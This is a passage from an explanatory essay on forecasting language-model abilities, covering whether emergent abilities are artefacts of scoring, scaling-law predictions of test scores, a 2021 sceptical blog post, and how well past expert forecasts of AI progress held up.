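Schaeffer and his co-authors found the same effect in real models. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic answers based on how close they were, its scores improved gradually with model size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give either full credit or none for each question.

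### How far the scoring argument goes

The five-word example assumes that whether each word is right is independent of the others, which is reasonable for the digits of a sum but much less so for facts. A model that correctly begins the title *One Hundred Years of Solitude* will almost certainly finish it. If the first word is right 35% of the time, and each later word is right 98% of the time when the earlier ones are, exact-match accuracy is 32%. As first-word accuracy rises to 95%, exact-match accuracy rises to 88% without a sudden jump.

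Many answers to trivia questions are only a word or two long, which may be why GPT-3's TriviaQA scores rose steadily from its smallest version to its largest, even under exact-match scoring. Factual recall was a surprise, but this steady improvement makes it a poor example of emergence in Wei's sense.

One objection to treating the jumps as a mirage is that people often need the whole answer. A telephone number with nine of its ten digits right is useless, so the sudden rise in exact match is real for the person making the call, even if the underlying improvement is smoother.

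The other is that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that performance on MMLU and some other tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's loss fell below a certain point, and then began to improve. They saw this even with measures that give partial credit. Their result supports Wei's description of MMLU, but forecasters can also use it, since they can predict when a planned model's loss will fall below that point.

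To forecast a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test, one has to predict the probabilities it will give the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and the most probable wrong option 0.25. If a larger model raises these to 0.30 and 0.28, the answer changes from wrong to right. If it raises them to 0.30 and 0.35, the answer stays wrong, although the right option gained just as much.

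### Predicting scores before training

Developers now try to forecast a large model's test scores before paying to train it. In a common method, they train a series of small models and use them to predict the large model's loss on the correct answers. They then convert the predicted loss into a score, using the relation between loss and accuracy in the small models.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, which Akshita Bhagia and colleagues released in late 2024, used small models to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models took about 1% of the computation needed for the large ones. On four multiple-choice tests, the predicted scores were within two points of the real ones.

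This success may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier results and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Factual knowledge looks easier to forecast, partly because scores tend to rise smoothly. The 2026 formulas for scholarly references and for retrieval both worked fairly well on models the researchers had not used to fit them. But they apply to tests that someone has already chosen, and they need results from smaller models.

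### A sceptic of scaling

Some people who followed the subject closely trusted the trend in loss and still expected too little. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling as models grew, and that a model with a low enough loss would need a large share of human abilities. He doubted how quickly those abilities would come. The trend would matter a great deal if each tenfold increase in size made models noticeably smarter, but hardly at all if that took a hundred such increases.

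He expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal". He thought most of the advance had already happened in the smallest of the new models, such as BERT-base, and that larger ones mainly made the same abilities more reliable and easier to use. As evidence, he pointed out that GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-large, which is 500 times smaller, on most of the tasks OpenAI used to compare them.

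For facts, this view has not held up. Calderon's group showed that larger Gemma 3 models had stored far more facts than the smallest one, and were not just better at using the same facts. In the essay, nost also expected little to come of models' abstract reasoning, but AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Developers had added new kinds of training by then, so this result doesn't show what size alone would have done. nost published the essay four months after writing it, and added that he no longer fully endorsed all of it.

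His argument about measurement has lasted better. A mouse that wants the food at the end of a maze has a reason to show that it can find its way, but a language model only continues a text. Many of the texts it learned from contain mistakes, so a wrong answer may be a good imitation of what a person would write. Prompting can therefore make a model seem less able than it is. It can also exaggerate the benefit of size, because larger models are better at working out which task the prompt describes. A rising score may reflect more knowledge, better recognition of the task, or both.

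He recommended fine-tuning models on the task, which gives them a direct signal of what the researcher wants. For factual questions, fine-tuning can also teach a model the test's common answers, a drawback he did not discuss. Zhong's group showed this with BERT, and the repeated questions showed it with T5.

### Wrong rates, missing questions and poor measurements

People often describe all of these misses as failures to predict AI, but they went wrong in different ways.

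The MMLU forecasters had a clear question, a published starting score and a date, but they got the rate of progress wrong. The straight-line extrapolation from GPT-2 to GPT-3 also got it wrong. Errors of this kind are the easiest to learn from because the forecaster finds out their size and direction.

The 2016 survey missed closed-book question answering because none of its questions covered it. Even if respondents had dated all 32 milestones perfectly, no one would have learned from their answers that networks would soon answer trivia questions from memory. Forecasters' accuracy on a survey's questions therefore doesn't show how many important questions the survey left out.

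The way GPT-3 was tested could make a forecast wrong. Including examples in the prompt doubled its score on Natural Questions. A forecaster who knew only the score without examples would have started from half of what the model could already do, and would have forecast too low a score even with a perfect estimate of the rate of progress.

The virology forecasters probably misjudged the rate of progress and also had poor information about the models of the time. The published medians don't show how much each problem contributed to the error. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask participants to estimate the best existing model's score, as well as when a model would match the virologists.

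### The forecasts that people forget

Stories about surprising abilities give a biased picture of how well people forecast, because people seldom tell stories about correct forecasts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the milestones from the 2016 survey and found that the experts had been too early on six and too late on six. Only one result, much less famous than GPT-3, fell outside their 90% ranges. They had been confident that AI would have beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, but it hadn't.

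More recent forecasts of AI test scores have also been fairly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five tests, none of them mainly about factual knowledge. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

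Even good forecasters should miss sometimes. The 2022 tournament that included MMLU had 38 questions with known answers by the time its organisers scored it. If every participant had given perfectly calibrated 90% ranges, about four results would still have fallen outside them. Someone who heard only about those four might conclude that the participants forecast badly.

The tournament's misses on AI all underestimated progress, so chance doesn't fully explain them. Across MMLU, two other tests and the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. The participants were not simply cautious about all technology, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as it did. Better language models probably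 raised most of the AI scores together, so the four AI results are not independent evidence.

An apparent failure can also prompt someone to check a forecast. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses predictions its author made in January 2026. By early March, the author thought one of them, about how long a software task AI could complete, was clearly too conservative. Later, a run of AI proofs seemed to refute a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. That prompted a review of all ten qualitative predictions, five months before they were due. On closer inspection, the apparent miss was more ambiguous than it had seemed.

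The history of factual recall has the same bias. Many papers repeat that LAMA's results were surprising, but far fewer mention that Kaplan and McCandlish had expected GPT-3 to keep improving with size, or that Shazeer had thought it worth testing T5 on trivia questions. Most researchers recorded no expectation before 2019, so nobody can count how many would have been right.
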